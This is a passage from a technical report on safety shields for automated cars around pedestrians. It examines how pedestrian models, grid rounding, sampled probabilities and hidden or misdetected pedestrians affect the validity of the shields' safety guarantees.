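number of standard deviations = (walking speed / σ) × √(number of steps)

Elderly people walk more slowly than other adults, but the model reduces their random movement by even more, from a σ of 2 m/s to 1 m/s. The model therefore underestimates the probability of steady walking most for elderly people, the slowest group. Shorter time steps make the error worse. With steps of an eighth of a second, the adult's four-second walk would have a probability of about 1 in 27,000, before any rounding.

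### What a fresh reading corrects

The shield reads the person's position again at every step, so it doesn't have to rely on a four-second forecast. If the person has come closer, the next calculation starts from the new position.

At parking-lot speeds, this solves most of the problem. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² from 2.8 m/s stops in 0.56 m, so its last chance to brake comes at most 0.7 seconds before it would reach the person. In that time, the model gives even the elderly person's steady walk a probability of more than 10%. A shield with an avoidance ratio of 0.9 would then require braking, if braking carries no risk.

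At higher speeds, the new reading can come too late. Suppose a car is moving at 10 m/s and an elderly person 10 m ahead is 1 m from the car's path, walking towards it at 1 m/s. Both will reach the crossing point in one second. If the car brakes now, it stops in about 7 m. If it coasts for half a second first, it has only 5 m left and can no longer stop in time.

In the model, the person has an 8% chance of covering that last metre within the second. The shield allows a risk of up to 10%, so it lets the car coast. Half a second later, the shield detects the person 0.5 m from the path and makes the car brake hard, but the car is still moving at about 5.5 m/s (20 km/h) when it reaches the person. For an adult walking at 1.4 m/s, the probability is 16%, so the shield would have braked in time.

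The new reading corrects the person's position but not their direction, since the model again treats turning back as no less likely than walking on. The car could estimate the person's velocity from two successive readings, but the model has no variable for it.

### A slippery road, a parked truck and a careless pedestrian

The crosswalk MDP includes three facts that both shields leave out. The first is a slipperiness factor, which sets how likely braking is to have no effect on the slippery part of the road. On the dry part, braking reduces the car's speed by 1 or 2 m/s per step. The second is whether a parked truck is blocking the car's view. The third is the hesitancy factor, which describes how much attention the pedestrian pays to the car. A higher value means less hesitation, despite the name. At 0 the person never steps within reach of the car, and at 1 they ignore it completely.

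The model has about 120,000 states, and each calculation generally takes less than a second. Friction, the truck and hesitancy stay the same throughout a scenario, so a program can solve the model separately for each setting instead of multiplying the number of states. A shield could also have one table for dry roads and another for ice. But the car would then have to measure the friction, and it cannot directly measure a pedestrian's hesitancy.

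Friction can matter more than anything the pedestrian does. Ice limits braking to roughly 2 m/s², so a car going 10 m/s needs 25 m to stop instead of about 7 m. The crosswalk game happens to assume braking of exactly 2 m/s², so its car could still slow down as planned on ice, but with no spare braking power to make up for rounding errors. The parking-lot model takes its braking from the digital twin and has no comparable margin for low friction.

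Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues also measure how much the car's driving could have affected the outcome. They call this the *scope of agency*:

scope of agency = collision probability under the worst policy − collision probability under the best policy

They calculate this gap for each state in a sequence of events and take the average. In the collision they studied, the average was 0.18. This limits what any shield could have achieved, because a shield can only replace one driving command with another. If the worst driving in some state led to a collision 60% of the time and the gap was 0.18, even a perfect shield could only reduce that to 42%.

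The comparison excludes policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 m, so a shield that braked earlier might have achieved more. The published definition of a collision includes every state in which the car and the person are within 5 m of each other along the road *or* across it, so a person 50 m ahead in the same lane would count as a collision. The "or" is probably a mistake for "and", but even with "and", a miss by several metres would count as a collision.

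The researchers then varied the slipperiness, the truck and the hesitancy factor at random. The average scope of agency rose to 0.33 over six scenarios and 0.50 over 21. According to Cano Córdoba's thesis, the scope is generally high when the road is less slippery, the truck is gone and the pedestrian's hesitancy is increased. Increased hesitancy here presumably means a higher hesitancy factor rather than a more cautious pedestrian, since even the worst driver would not hit a fully cautious pedestrian.

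A shield without a friction variable may not brake until the car is on ice, where braking hardly works. It could have helped by slowing the car beforehand.

### Steering around people

Cano Córdoba notes that a gentle turn would sometimes avoid a pedestrian more efficiently than braking, and that a larger model could include steering.

Leaving out steering also makes the parking-lot model less accurate, because the model assumes the car keeps going straight. If the car drives at 2.8 m/s around a curve with a 6 m radius, close to the tightest turn many cars can make, after two seconds it is about 2.4 m to the side of where the model places it. The shield could brake for someone the car is turning away from, or fail to brake for someone on the inside of the curve. Fresh readings limit this error too, since the car turns very little in the 0.56 m it needs to stop.

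To include steering, the model would have to store the car's heading and sideways position. Eight headings and eleven sideways positions would increase the 7,986 states estimated earlier for a 2 m grid to about 703,000. If each of the seven pedal commands could also be combined with five steering commands, the program would have to check 440 times as many combinations of state and command.

Controlling the brakes separately from the steering can also be dangerous. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving car with a safety system that braked sharply when the car strayed from its planned path and came too close to an obstacle. Another component protected the steering by limiting how fast the wheels could turn at low speed. In a tight turn next to a concrete barrier, the car couldn't steer quickly enough and strayed from its path. The safety system then slowed the car, which tightened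 the steering limit further, and the car could get stuck stuttering in the middle of an intersection. Each component worked as intended, but their parameters were an unfortunate choice. A shield that controls only the pedals could cause similar trouble, because its model has no information about the intended steering.

The gridworld car can avoid a pedestrian by turning. The model has no speed variable, so its rule against speeding near a pedestrian defines speeding as going straight twice in a row. In one CARLA test, the car has just gone straight when it reaches an intersection with a pedestrian nearby, so it turns right.

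### People who respond to the car

Real pedestrians respond to cars, but in the parking-lot model a person moves the same way whether the car is parked or driving straight at them. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) review the evidence on these responses and train a simulated pedestrian that reproduces ten kinds of behaviour.

Some of these responses make a collision less likely. People hesitate at the kerb, abandon a crossing they have just begun, and run or step back when a car comes too close. Others increase the danger. After a long wait, people accept smaller gaps in the traffic, but none of the four models includes waiting time. Some studies find that if two cars would take the same time to arrive, people are more willing to step out in front of the faster one, perhaps because it is further away.

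People also need time to react. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, a pedestrian takes an average of 0.35 seconds to start moving after deciding to, then walks at 1.2 m/s or runs at 3 m/s. Even a runner would cover less than 0.5 m in the first half second, while the crosswalk game allows 1 m, but after about one second the runner has gone further than the game allows. The game is therefore again too cautious over short times and not cautious enough over longer ones.

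It would be risky to make a shield less cautious by counting on pedestrians to yield. In simulations from *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, pedestrians yielded more than 60% of the time when the car was within 5 m and moving faster than 2.5 m/s. These conditions nearly match the crosswalk game's definition of unsafe, and a shield that relied on yielding there could be wrong nearly 40% of the time. Pedestrians walking slowly or slowing down were more likely to yield than those speeding up, so a velocity variable would help predict both where a person will be and whether they will stop.

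A shield's braking can change what people do. Wang and colleagues report that pedestrians start crossing earlier when a car approaches slowly or stops further away, so early braking can lead someone to step into the road. This is harmless as long as the car waits. But if a shield with delayed observations switched on and off at a crosswalk, as in the two-car test in CARLA, a pedestrian might start crossing when the car first braked and be in the lane when it sped up again. *Walking with Robots* (2026) cites observations of a related difficulty in real traffic, called the "halting problem", in which other road users can't tell whether a self-driving car that stops is yielding.

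The worst-case game covers these responses as long as nobody moves faster than 2 m/s, but the parking-lot MDP doesn't. Even a model fitted to recordings of real people could become outdated once pedestrians learn how the car behaves. The chicken experiment recorded 27 people each crossing 20 times in front of a real autonomous vehicle. Nobody was hit, but there were three emergency stops. The participants involved said they had been deliberately testing the human safety operator and would have been less aggressive without one. In the version of the game that best fitted the data, a crash was only as bad as losing three seconds. People who know that a car has a reliable shield might be similarly aggressive.

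### People who move together

The separate shields in the parking lot can't account for one person following another. A child may run after a friend, and a group may start to cross as soon as one member steps out.

In the earlier example of five people, each with a 10% chance of being hit, the chance of hitting at least one was 41%. That figure assumes the five move independently. If they always step out together, the chance falls to 10%, but the car hits all five if it hits anyone. The average number of people hit is 0.5 in both cases. Separate shields can't distinguish five independent people from a group, although a regulator might judge the two cases very differently.

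Groups are less of a problem in the crosswalk game because, for each pedestrian, braking is safe whenever any command is. The parking-lot MDP could use a single yes-or-no variable to record whether anyone nearby has started to cross, which would take less computation than tracking a second person in full. This would only double the number of states, but engineers would need data on how often people follow one another.

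### The price of another variable

*Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of how pedestrians respond to convoys of automated trucks, lists sixteen factors that influence whether people accept a gap in traffic. They include age, luggage, group size, waiting time, vehicle size, weather and lighting. Adding each factor to the parking-lot model as a yes-or-no variable would multiply the number of states by 2^16, from 7,986 to about 523 million.

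Actual computing times depend only partly on the number of states. The size of the two-car game below is derived from its published variable ranges, and the times for both games are for shields without delay.

| Model | States | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk game | Not published | 0.8 s |
| Two-car game | About 1.15 million | 1.5 s |
| Crosswalk MDP | About 120,000 | Generally under 1 s per calculation |
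| Gridworld, 3 × 3, fastest route | 2,916 | 51 s |
| Gridworld, 3 × 3, with a pedestrian rule | 26,244 | 350 to 475 s |
| Gridworld, 4 × 4, fastest route | 708,588 | Timed out |
| Gridworld, 4 × 4, with a pedestrian rule | About 6.4 million | Timed out |

Planning for the gridworld car takes far longer per state because the car can see only the traffic lights directly ahead. The program has to account for what the other lights might be showing, which is much harder than planning with full information. The times also come from different software and computers, so they are only roughly comparable.

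The two-car game includes the other road user's speed, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues still computed its shield in 1.5 seconds. Adding a velocity variable for pedestrians should therefore be computationally feasible. In the parking-lot model, a variable with nine values (standing still or walking in one of eight directions) would increase the estimated number of states from 7,986 to 71,874, still fewer than in the crosswalk MDP.

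Even a crude velocity variable could make a large difference. If people had a 90% chance of keeping their speed and direction at each half-second step, the probability of walking steadily for four seconds would be 0.9^8, or 43%, instead of about 2%. The 90% is illustrative, and a real model would need figures from recordings of pedestrians. Cano Córdoba's thesis also says that representing people's velocities in more detail would make the model significantly more useful.

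When a model is still too large, engineers can divide the problem into short stretches of road. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a road network in which any cell might contain an obstacle, giving about 10^87 states. Planning only a short distance ahead reduced each problem to at most 4,608 states, which a laptop solved in about 1.5 seconds. This reduction relies on an added assumption that obstacles never surround the car.

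## When does a simplified model still give a valid guarantee?

A simplified model gives a valid guarantee only if it includes everything dangerous that the real car and the real pedestrian can do. Such a model is called a *sound abstraction*. Planning over a short stretch of road saves a lot of computation, but the proof of safety no longer applies if obstacles surround the car. Leaving out a variable or rounding a distance can also invalidate the proof.

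### What soundness requires

On a grid with 2 m cells, the state "10 m from the crosswalk" stands for every distance between 9 and 11 m. The abstraction is sound if it meets two conditions:

1. If a command can take the car from one real situation to another, the same command can lead from the model state for the old situation to the model state for the new one.
2. If a real situation is unsafe, its model state is unsafe too.

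*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) applies these conditions to grids. A cell leads to every cell reachable from any situation inside it, and counts as safe only if every situation inside it is safe. Commands that are safe for the cells are then safe for the continuous system.

Suppose the car starts in a cell of the winning region, which contains no unsafe situations. The shield ensures that every possible next cell in the model is also in that region. The model includes every cell the real car can reach, so the real car stays in the region and remains safe. The same argument applies to each later step.

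However, a safe way of driving can exist even when the model contains none. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a point circles a round obstacle and never touches it. On a coarse square grid, the cells that overlap the obstacle are unsafe. Some points in the neighbouring cells move into those cells, so the neighbours become unsafe too, and eventually the algorithm marks every cell unsafe. This doesn't happen if the grid uses the point's angle and its distance from the centre, because that distance never changes and so no point moves from a safe cell to an unsafe one.

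A similar change of coordinates might help near pedestrians. While a car brakes at a constant rate b, the gap to a standing person minus the remaining braking distance, v²/(2b), stays constant, because this difference is the gap left when the car stops. A grid based on this quantity could be coarser than one based on distance, though neither of Cano Córdoba's shields uses it.

### Leaving out a variable

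Suppose a car can brake at 7 m/s² on a dry road and 2 m/s² on ice. If it brakes from 10 m/s for half a second, it slows to 6.5 m/s on the dry road and 9 m/s on ice. A model without a friction variable is sound only if it includes both speeds as possible results of braking. If it includes only 6.5 m/s, a car on ice reaches a state outside the model.

Including both speeds makes the shield more cautious. The opponent in the safety game can choose ice at every step, so the car must always allow 25 m to stop, even on a dry road where 7 m would be enough. The crosswalk game treats walking direction the same way, by allowing movement in any direction at up to 2 m/s.

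The parking-lot MDP uses the same probabilities for a pedestrian walking towards the car's path as for one walking away. A sound MDP without a direction variable would need a range of probabilities wide enough to cover both cases.

The commands in the model must also be possible in reality. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Shield Synthesis for Real*, describe an engine controller that must keep the fuel-mixture error below 0.2 in one mode and below 0.02 in another. A shield that treats these limits as two unrelated true-or-false conditions can require an error that is both at least 0.2 and below 0.02. Wu and colleagues identify such impossible combinations and exclude them when they compute the shield. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, add similar conditions so that the true-or-false version has a solution exactly when the original numerical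 problem has one.

### Rounding on a 2 m grid

The crosswalk game uses 2 m cells and half-second steps. Cano Córdoba doesn't specify how the game rounds distances, so for illustration, the figures here assume that it rounds each new distance to the nearest multiple of 2 m.

As in the parking-lot model, rounding can keep a slow car from moving at all. At 1 m/s, a car 10 m from the crosswalk covers 0.5 m in one step, and the remaining 9.5 m rounds up to 10 m. The modelled car therefore never arrives, although the real one reaches the crosswalk in ten seconds. At 10 m/s, a car braking at 2 m/s² covers 4.75 m in one step, which rounds down to 4 m.

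For the model to be sound, each command must be able to lead to either neighbouring cell. The state "30 m" stands for distances between 29 and 31 m. After travelling 4.75 m, the car is between 24.25 and 26.25 m from the crosswalk. This range includes parts of the cells for 24 m and 26 m, so the model must allow the car to advance by either 4 or 6 m. The table applies this to a car that brakes from 10 to 3 m/s.

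| Speed at start of step | Real distance | Nearest cell | Both cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 4.75 m | 4 m | 4 or 6 m |
| 9 m/s | 4.25 m | 4 m | 4 or 6 m |
| 8 m/s | 3.75 m | 4 m | 2 or 4 m |
| 7 m/s | 3.25 m | 4 m | 2 or 4 m |
| 6 m/s | 2.75 m | 2 m | 2 or 4 m |
| 5 m/s | 2.25 m | 2 m | 2 or 4 m |
| 4 m/s | 1.75 m | 2 m | 0 or 2 m |
| Total | 22.75 m | 22 m | Up to 30 m |

With nearest-cell rounding, the errors happen to cancel almost completely in this example, but at a steady 1 m/s they never do. The sound model never underestimates the distance, but it can overestimate it by up to 7.25 m. The real car can't gain distance from rounding at every step, but the model doesn't record where in a cell the car is, so the opponent can choose the longer distance each time. With 0.5 m cells, the maximum would be 24.5 m, only 1.75 m too high, but the model would need four times as many distances.

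Some CARLA runs reached states with no safe command. If those runs started in the winning region, the crosswalk game must have left out some movements of the simulated car.

### Why weak brakes are not enough

The crosswalk game models weaker brakes than the simulated car has, but that alone doesn't make its guarantee valid. If the simulated car brakes at 8 m/s², it slows from 10 to 6 m/s in one step, while the game includes only a drop to 9 m/s. The guarantee therefore also depends on the assumption that a slower car further back is never in more danger, which is usually true when a person is ahead.

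Cano Córdoba and colleagues overstated how quickly the car accelerates, which is cautious if the danger comes from speeding up. It may not be cautious when two cars approach a crossing. If the shield relies on the car accelerating out of the other car's path, a real car with less power may not get clear in time. A sound model would include both the weakest and the strongest response to each pedal.

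A collision can also go undetected between checks. Suppose a car is moving at 20 m/s and a person is 6 m ahead. The published rule doesn't count this as unsafe, because the distance is more than 5 m. Half a second later, the car has travelled 10 m and the person is behind it, which the rule doesn't count as unsafe either. The game therefore allows the car to coast, even though it would have driven through the person's position if they were in its lane. A car that had obeyed the shield from further away would have slowed down long before, so this flaw matters mainly when a person first appears at close range. To fix it, the model would have to check the whole movement during a step.

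### Merging values beyond a cut-off

Some quantities, such as the number of cars waiting at a traffic light, have no natural upper limit. In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) built shields for traffic lights. They chose a cut-off for each queue and merged longer queues into the cut-off state. With a cut-off of 3, the state "3" means three or more cars, and the probability of reaching it is the sum of the probabilities of reaching 3, 4, 5 and so on.

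The merged state then behaves as if exactly three cars were waiting. If queues change by at most one car per step, the model allows the queue to drop to 2 in the next step, even if ten cars are really waiting. The model also includes the real outcome, a queue of at least 3, so a worst-case game built this way could be sound, but the model's probabilities are wrong for long queues.

Coarse cut-offs also affected how well the shields performed. The shields were meant to balance the queues in the two directions, with a penalty for each intervention. With a cut-off of 3, the model could represent an imbalance of at most three cars. Shields with a high penalty rarely intervened until Pranger and colleagues raised the cut-offs to match the queues they observed. Shields with higher cut-offs take longer to compute, from 0.06 seconds for a cut-off of 4 to 15 seconds for 30.

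These shields reduced waiting times, so a modelling error would cause delays rather than injuries. For a car, whether merging states is safe depends on which way the model rounds the values. Treating a person 150 m away as if they were 100 m away is cautious, but treating a car at 25 m/s as if it were at 20 m/s is dangerous because the car needs more room to stop than the model assumes.

### Sampling the cells

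For a continuous system, computing every cell a command can reach may be very slow, and for some systems no general method exists. Brorholt and colleagues (2023) instead place evenly spaced points in each cell, simulate one step from each point and record which cells the simulations reach.

Brorholt and colleagues tested the method on cruise control, in which a car follows another as closely as possible without hitting it. On a grid of about 190,000 cells, the method classified even the starting position as unsafe. With about 1.5 million cells, it produced a shield in 13 to 36 minutes, depending on the number of points. With that shield active, a controller that chose its commands at random completed a million runs without a crash. From this, they conclude with 99% confidence that at least 99.9995% of such runs are safe.

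This is strong evidence but not a proof, because the samples may miss a cell that the car can reach. In another test, where a player has to keep a ball bouncing, the shield failed in at least one run with two sample points along each axis of a cell, and in none with four. A program that includes every reachable cell also produced a shield for the ball, and that shield is safe by construction. The program took 41 hours, compared with 19 minutes for sampling on the same grid, and the two shields largely agreed.

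A model that misses transitions can even yield a shield where a sound model would yield none. For a voltage converter on a coarse grid, sampling two points per axis produced a shield, but sampling three or four classified the starting state as unsafe, presumably because the extra points revealed transitions that the smaller sample had missed. The two-point shield still passed all its tests, so passing many tests doesn't show that a model is sound.

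### Making a pedestrian model more general

Sampling a pedestrian is harder than sampling a car. In *Environment Modeling During Model Checking of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Jiang (2021) generalize a few examples written by experts into models. Their method tests a finished controller, but the same models could be used to compute a shield.

In their case study, a car and a pedestrian meet at an intersection with traffic lights. One pedestrian model obeys the lights and takes between 1 and 4 seconds to cross. The other takes equally long but may cross on red. Chen and Jiang generalise them with three rules:

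- Widen the range of times at which something can happen. The law-abiding pedestrian may now take up to 10 seconds to cross, and the other up to 15.
- Remove a signal that the pedestrian was waiting for, so that a model of someone who waits for green becomes a model of someone who may cross at any time.
- Merge two models that differ only in their times, keeping the earliest start and the latest finish of each range.

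Each rule provably keeps every sequence of events that the car could have observed before the rule was applied, with the same timing. This is the same idea as the first condition for soundness. If a controller is safe with the most general model, it is safe with every pedestrian that the model covers.

But if the controller fails, the general model may not show why. The cause could be someone crossing on red, someone walking slowly, or a combination of events that no real person would produce. Chen and Jiang go back through the more specific models to find the first one in which the failure appears.

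Chen and Jiang tried this on a deliberately faulty car that drives off whenever its light is green. As expected, it hit the pedestrian who crossed on red. It also hit a law-abiding pedestrian who had started on green and was still in the road when the lights changed. This second collision happened only in the widened model, because the original law-abiding pedestrian always finished in time. They then created a third model with only slow, law-abiding pedestrians and confirmed that the long crossing time was the cause.

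Neither of the original models included this person. But the general model still has a limit of 15 seconds, so its guarantee wouldn't cover somebody who needs 20.

### What 100 samples can miss

Cano Córdoba ran the parking-lot car's digital twin 100 times for each combination of speed and pedal range. An outcome with probability p has a (1 − p)^100 chance of never appearing in 100 independent samples, which is about 5% when p = 3%. An outcome that is absent from the samples may therefore still have a probability near 3%.

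The car model has 77 such combinations. If each had one important outcome with a probability of 3%, that outcome would probably be missing from about four of them. At a probability of 1%, it would be missing from about 28. An event with a 3% chance at each step has a 26% chance of happening at least once in ten steps.

The probabilities may also not match how often a particular controller gets each result. The samples within a combination differ because Cano Córdoba drew different speeds and pedal positions from a range. Suppose the twin always gives the same result for the same speed and pedal position, and 30% of the samples show no slowing after rounding. A controller that always uses the weakest braking in that range might then get no slowing every time, not 30% of the time.

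### Shields for uncertain probabilities

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces each estimated probability with the range of probabilities compatible with the samples, calculated using the standard Clopper–Pearson formula. If a car fails to slow down in 30 of 100 samples, the 95% interval for the probability of failure is about 21% to 40%. If it slows down in all 100, the interval is 0% to 3.6%.

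The shield then treats the probabilities as the choice of an opponent, who can pick any values within the intervals:

risk(s) = the smallest value, over all commands, of the largest possible sum of P(s′) × risk(s′)

The sum covers all possible next states s′. Suppose braking leaves a collision risk of 1% if the car slows down and 10% if it doesn't. With the estimated 30% chance that the car doesn't slow down, the total risk is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10%, or 3.7%. With the worst value in the interval, 40%, it is 4.6%. Braking would therefore meet a shield's 4% limit in the first calculation but not in the second.

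A large model needs wider intervals, because all of them must be correct at once. With 1,000 unknown probabilities and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval may be wrong only 0.005% of the time. The upper end of the interval for an outcome that never appeared in 100 samples then rises from 3.6% to about 10%.

No number of samples can prove that an outcome is impossible. Without further assumptions, the opponent could always give a small probability to a sudden jump into a collision. The method therefore requires the engineers to know either which transitions are possible or the lowest probability that any possible transition can have.

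Suppose every possible outcome has a probability of at least 1%. If the same outcome occurs in 368 samples in a row, a single 95% interval is narrow enough to rule out any other outcome. If the minimum probability is one in a million, ruling out other outcomes takes about 3.7 million samples for each state and command. Nobody knows the minimum probability that a child will run into the street from the kerb.

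If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every controller that follows the shield keeps the total risk within the limit. The 95% confidence is separate from this limit. It means that up to 5% of the time, the data could produce intervals that miss the true probabilities, and then the guarantee doesn't apply.

The shield avoids the conflict that Heck and colleagues found by requiring extra information from the controller. With each command, the controller divides its remaining risk allowance among the possible next states. At the fork with two streets, it might assign 100% to the left street and 0% to the right. The shield checks that the average stays within the limit, even with the worst probabilities in the intervals.

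The experiments used a media-streaming problem, a gridworld and PAC-MAN, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and command. When samples were scarce, shields based on single estimates earned high rewards but often broke the safety limit. The robust shields met the limit but earned lower rewards when samples were scarce, and with very few samples some could not be built. With more data, their rewards approached those of a shield built with the true probabilities. Each measurement used only 15 test runs, repeated for three random seeds, so the theorem is better evidence of safety than the measured rates.

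The parking-lot shield uses single estimates for the car, so it has the weakness found in these experiments. Intervals would account for the small samples but not for differences between the digital twin and a real car. They also wouldn't help with the pedestrian probabilities, which come from an assumed normal distribution rather than from samples.

Even with recordings of real pedestrians, the guarantee would not be valid if the model still had no direction variable. The theorem for learned models assumes that each transition in the simplified model has one true probability. With enough data, the interval for that probability would shrink around the average for people walking in all directions, and the shield would still underestimate the risk from a person walking steadily towards the car's path.

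### When the car leaves the model

The crosswalk game covers speeds up to 20 m/s and distances up to 100 m, so a car moving at 22 m/s has no entry in the table. Cano Córdoba does not define what the shield does in this case or in states with no safe command. The result would depend on the implementation, which might forward the controller's command, repeat the last one or stop with an error.

The only fallbacks hinted at in the thesis are full braking at low speeds and giving AEB priority over the shield. Full braking is a reasonable default when a person is ahead, but at a crossing it may stop the car in another vehicle's path.

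The calculation behind a worst-case shield could supply a better rule for states outside the winning region. The backward search adds these states in rounds, and the round number is the number of steps the opponent needs to force an unsafe state. The shield could choose the command whose worst outcome has the highest round number, which gives the pedestrian the most time to move away. A probabilistic shield could similarly choose the command with the lowest risk.

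Neither rule works for a situation that isn't in the table, but AEB does because it needs no table. However, at 22 m/s, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 35 m to stop, so an AEB system that starts braking only one second before impact would hit the person at about 13 m/s.

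## What happens when a pedestrian is hidden or misread?

AEB needs no table, but like a shield it can respond only to people the car has detected. Every calculation so far has started from a pedestrian at a known position. In traffic, that starting point can be wrong in three ways:

- The person is out of view, for instance behind a parked truck. This is called *occlusion*.
- The person is in view, but the perception software doesn't detect them.
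- The software detects something but gives it the wrong class or the wrong likely path.

The parking-lot shield uses one table per detected pedestrian and allows only commands that all the tables allow. If the software detects nobody, there are no tables, so the shield allows every command, including full throttle past a truck with a child behind it. The result is the same whether the truck hid the child or the software missed them. The crosswalk shield has the same gap, because the pedestrian's position is one of the values it looks up.

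A person whom the software detects but misreads gets some protection. The crosswalk game allows for any movement up to 2 m/s, so a wrong guess about the person's path does no harm. But misclassifying the person can remove the protection entirely, because the game leaves out anyone labelled as a parked car.

In the parking lot, the pedestrian's class determines which table the shield uses. With half-second steps, the model gives a child a 17% chance of getting at least 2 m closer to the car's path within a second, but an elderly person only a 0.2% chance. If a child is 2 m from the path and the software classifies the child as an elderly person, a shield with an avoidance ratio of 0.9 could let the car drive on when the correct table would have made it brake.

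### Tracking everyone who might be there

A shield can also work without knowing the current state. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, describe one that keeps a list of every state the system might be in. It updates the list after each command in two steps:

1. It replaces each state on the list with all the states that could follow it.
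2. It removes the states that could not have produced the latest sensor reading.

The shield allows a command only if every list of possible states that could result still leaves a safe way to continue. A delay-resilient shield also checks a set of possible states, but it starts from an observation that is late but correct, whereas here the observation may have missed the pedestrian.

Suppose a car is approaching a parked truck and its sensors show an empty road. The shield's list of possibilities then has two entries: nobody is there, or someone is behind the truck. Half a second later, that person could be visible at the truck's edge. If the next reading is empty, the shield rules out a person at the edge. But it must choose the command before that reading arrives, so it allows only speeds at which the car could still avoid someone who appears there.

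The method needs no probabilities. Its guarantee is absolute, so the method forbids any command that is unsafe in even one state on the list, however unlikely that state is.

As in any sound abstraction, the model must include every transition that the real system can make, and it may include extra ones. But if the specification also requires that the car be able to reach its destination, the model's transitions must match the real ones exactly, since an extra transition could add a route to the model that doesn't exist in reality. Carr and colleagues used this kind of specification because a shield that only avoids danger can end up blocking every action.

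Experiments with the shield used six small grid problems, none involving cars. One learning algorithm broke the safety rules in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes without a shield, and in none with it. Without the shield, giving the learner the list of possible states was not enough to make it safe.

In one of the problems, an agent with a short range of vision has to reach an exit while avoiding capture by a faster robot. It can scan the whole grid instead of moving. At one point, the shield blocked two of the agent's moves because the robot might have been nearby, and the agent scanned. A car could do something similar by creeping forward until its sensors have a view past the truck.

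### What the shield must know about the sensor

Carr and colleagues allow the model to be wrong about how likely each transition is, but not about which readings the sensor can produce in each state. A pedestrian the sensor fails to detect is therefore harder to handle than one who is hidden from view.

If the model assumes that the software always detects a person in plain view, a single missed detection removes the true state from the shield's list of possible states. The list may then contain only "nobody is there", in which case the shield allows the car to accelerate towards the person. If the model allows for missed detections, an empty reading never rules out a person, so the shield has to treat every stretch of road as if someone might be standing there, and the car can hardly move.

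A shield that uses probabilities can tolerate an imperfect detector. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person is standing in view beside the road, and the software misses 5% of people and never raises a false alarm. After one empty reading, the probability that someone is there falls to:

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) = 0.55%

A second empty reading lowers the estimated chance that a pedestrian is there to about 0.03%, if the two misses are independent. They often won't be, because software that misses a person in dark clothes in one image will probably miss them in the next. The second reading then adds almost no information. An engineer would therefore need to measure how long misses last as well as how often they happen.

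### How fast can a car pass a parked truck?

When a pedestrian is hidden, the main question is how fast the car can go and still stop in time. Suppose a person steps out from in front of a parked truck and crosses the road at speed u. The sideways gap between the truck and the car's path is w, so the person reaches the path after w/u seconds. The car travels at speed v, takes τ seconds to detect the person and apply the brakes, and then slows at rate b.

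The most dangerous moment for the person to appear is when the car would reach the crossing point just as they do. The car is then v × w/u away. If it were further away, it would have more room to stop. If it were closer and kept going, its front would already have passed when the person reached its path. The car can stop in time if:

vτ + v²/(2b) ≤ v × w/u

Dividing by v and rearranging gives the highest safe speed:

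v = 2b × (w/u − τ)

The table uses braking of 7 m/s² and a delay of 0.3 seconds.

| Gap between truck and car's path | Person walking at 1.4 m/s | Person running at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 5.8 m/s (21 km/h) | 0.5 m/s (2 km/h) |
| 1.5 m | 10.8 m/s (39 km/h) | 2.8 m/s (10 km/h) |
| 2 m | 15.8 m/s (57 km/h) | 5.1 m/s (18 km/h) |

At these speeds, the front of the car won't hit the person, but the person can still run into its side. On ice, with braking of 2 m/s² and a gap of 1.5 m, the limit falls to 11 km/h for a walker and 3 km/h for a runner.

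An extra half metre of space raises the limit by 18 km/h for a walker and 8 km/h for a runner. Moving over can therefore be as useful as slowing down, but neither of Cano Córdoba's shields can steer.

The simplest way to include hidden people in a shield's model is to assume a *phantom pedestrian* is waiting behind every object that could hide one. In the crosswalk game, which ignores sideways distance, the car would have to slow to 7 km/h for every parked truck.

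### Estimating the risk from hidden people

In *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, Thornton (2018) made the car's speed depend on how likely it was that someone was hidden. In the simulated scene, a large vehicle is parked just before a crosswalk. The model has only three state variables: the car's speed, its distance along the path and whether a pedestrian is crossing, which the car can't observe directly. Instead, the car receives a yes-or-no detection and a count of the map tiles on the road ahead that its laser sensor can't see. It uses these to update the probability that someone is crossing, then chooses a speed between 0% and 100% of the planned one.

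Thornton compared this controller with a simple rule that slows the car in proportion to the number of hidden tiles. With a pedestrian behind the parked vehicle, the simple rule slowed the car but then let it speed up again, and the car narrowly missed the pedestrian. The probabilistic controller slowed the car to about 2 m/s. At low speed its steering system plans less far ahead, so it could no longer find a way around the parked vehicle, and the car got stuck behind it. Thornton calls this behavior too conservative.

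The sensor model probably contributed. When nobody is crossing, it treats a detection and a non-detection as equally likely. When somebody is crossing, a detection is only 30% more likely, which could mean a probability of 65% (a relative increase) or 80% (an increase in percentage points). If the car starts out 50% sure that someone is there, one reading without a detection lowers this only to 41% or 29%, respectively. Thornton names the sensor model as the part that most needs improvement.

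The solution method also assumes that everything will be visible at the next step. The controller therefore assigns no value to creeping forward for a better view, which a careful human driver would do.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues used a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of meeting a specification, to mask commands that were not safe enough for a learned driving policy to choose. This is essentially a probabilistic pre-shield. Carr and colleagues list it among the methods that don't deal with partial observability, so it is more relevant to the history of shields than to work on occlusion.

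*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* combines a safety rule with an estimate of the hidden risk. The first step is to simulate many ten-second drives from each combination of position and speed, in which the car cruises until it detects a pedestrian and then brakes. The safety probability, Ψ, for each combination is the share of drives without a collision.

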